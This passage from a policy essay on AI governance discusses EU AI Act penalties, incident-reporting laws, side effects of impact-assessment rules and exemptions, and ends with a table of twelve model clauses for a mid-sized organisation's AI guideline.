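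The EU's fines are much larger. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for deployers who breach their main duties. But its list of those duties does not include Article 27, so each member state has to set the penalty for skipping a fundamental rights assessment. A company operating in several countries may face very different penalties for the same omission.

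Regulators can learn of problems sooner if organisations have to report them. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. The shorter deadline gives officials more time to respond, but early reports will contain more mistakes. Both laws cover rare and very serious events, so an organisation that wants to learn about lost bookings and unfair queues has to set a lower threshold for itself.

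Employees often know about breaches before anyone else. Katyal argues for protecting whistleblowers because companies can keep outsiders from examining their algorithms by treating them as trade secrets. Protecting whistleblowers is also cheap for a mid-sized organisation, which may have no budget for audits but has staff who see the system every day.

Shutting down an unapproved system may deter more than a fine, because the manager who wanted the system loses it. M-25-21 takes this approach with federal agencies. Neither a fine nor a shutdown helps the people already affected, though, so a guideline should also let them have a person review their cases.

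### Side effects of the guideline itself

Guidelines, like AI systems, can have unintended effects. The best known is box-ticking, which efforts to save time can encourage. Under the 2026 regulation, EU deployers may copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment into their fundamental rights assessment, and the AI Office must offer a template that can work as an automated tool. These measures save people from writing the same description twice, but they also make it easy to complete the document without thinking about anyone's rights.

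In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, the European Commission invites comments on the draft template until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try it on one of their own systems. A trial like this is a good idea for any guideline. It would be more informative if the testers also looked for harms without the template, so that the Commission could see which ones the template missed.

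Definitions tend to narrow over time, because the organisations that would have to comply have a strong reason to contest them. In 2026 the EU narrowed "safety component", a term that helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer count, unless their failure would endanger people. The change should spare many harmless products from the high-risk rules. But it might also exclude the maintenance software in the "sticky story", which could be classed as an efficiency tool and which neglected the accessible lift without failing.

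Compliance costs can favour large firms, because much of the cost is the same whatever a firm's size. If an assessment costs €20,000, a developer with 1,000 customers spends €20 on each, while one with ten customers spends €2,000. The EU now offers simplified documentation to small and medium-sized companies and to the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", so that a growing company does not face every rule at once. Colorado's act exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from several duties. But a small company's hiring tool can reject as many people as a large company's. Relief based on size should therefore reduce paperwork without weakening safeguards, and the amount of testing a system needs should depend on the stakes.

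A guideline's start date also affects how developers behave. The EU's high-risk rules generally exempt systems already on the market by their start date, unless the design later changes significantly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the 2026 regulation clarified who benefits from this exemption. *AI Omnibus*, by ECNL, a European civil society organisation that opposed the delay, predicts that developers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the rules apply. It is too early to know whether they will, but the exemption gives them a clear incentive to do so. It could also discourage developers from improving an old system, because a significant change would bring it under the rules. A drafter can avoid both problems by setting a date by which existing systems must comply.

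One rule can also obstruct another. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, and without this data an organisation may be unable to check whether its system discriminates. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but it does not require them to check for bias.

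### Model clauses for a mid-sized organisation

These clauses are for an organisation of a few hundred people that buys most of its AI systems, such as a housing association or a group of clinics. They do not replace any legal duty.

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| **1. Scope.** This guideline covers every AI system whose output affects how we treat a person, however much weight staff give it. Anyone who considers a system exempt records why in a register that all staff can read. | New York employers could exempt themselves without leaving a trace. |
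| **2. Uses.** The system's owner writes down its purpose and the other uses we can expect, and asks the supplier about known limitations before we sign. | Intended purpose leaves out predictable misuse, and a supplier's terms may end its duty to help. |
| **3. Timing.** The owner assesses the system before we sign a contract and again before it affects anyone, including in a pilot. | Late assessments rarely change the main decision, and pilots can hurt people. |
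| **4. Harms.** The assessment describes each harm in plain words before choosing a measure, and includes harms from a system that works as intended. We treat an unknown risk as high until someone investigates. | Measures can replace the harms they stand for, and Canada's scoring rewards ignorance. |
| **5. People.** The owner consults front-line staff and people the system will affect, pays outside participants, and answers their advice in writing. | They often foresee what developers miss, and optional consultation is easy to skip. |
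| **6. Decision.** A senior person outside the project approves, limits or refuses the system within 20 working days and signs the reasons. Without a signature, we do not deploy. | An assessment that nobody can act on changes little. |
| **7. Stopping.** The approval names the results that would make us switch the system off, who does it, and what we will use instead. | People explain away bad results, and a rollback needs something to return to. |
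| **8. Publication.** We publish a one-page summary of every assessment, including for systems we reject, and state what the assessment changed. | Outsiders cannot learn from decisions they never see. |
| **9. Repeats.** The owner repeats the assessment every year, and sooner if the system, its users' behaviour or the pattern of complaints changes. | A system's effects can change while its software stays the same. |
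| **10. Breach.** We switch off any system that lacks approval, have a person review the cases it affected, and protect staff who report it. | Fines and complaints miss most breaches, and neither puts right the harm. |
| **11. Proportion.** Low-stakes systems need only a one-page assessment. The stakes, not the size of the budget, decide which systems qualify. | Fixed costs burden small projects, but a cheap system can do serious harm. |
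| **12. This guideline.** Each year, someone who did not write it checks a random sample of exemptions and approvals and reports which decisions it changed. Existing systems must comply within 12 months. | Guidelines have unintended effects too, and permanent exemptions for old systems encourage people to rush. |
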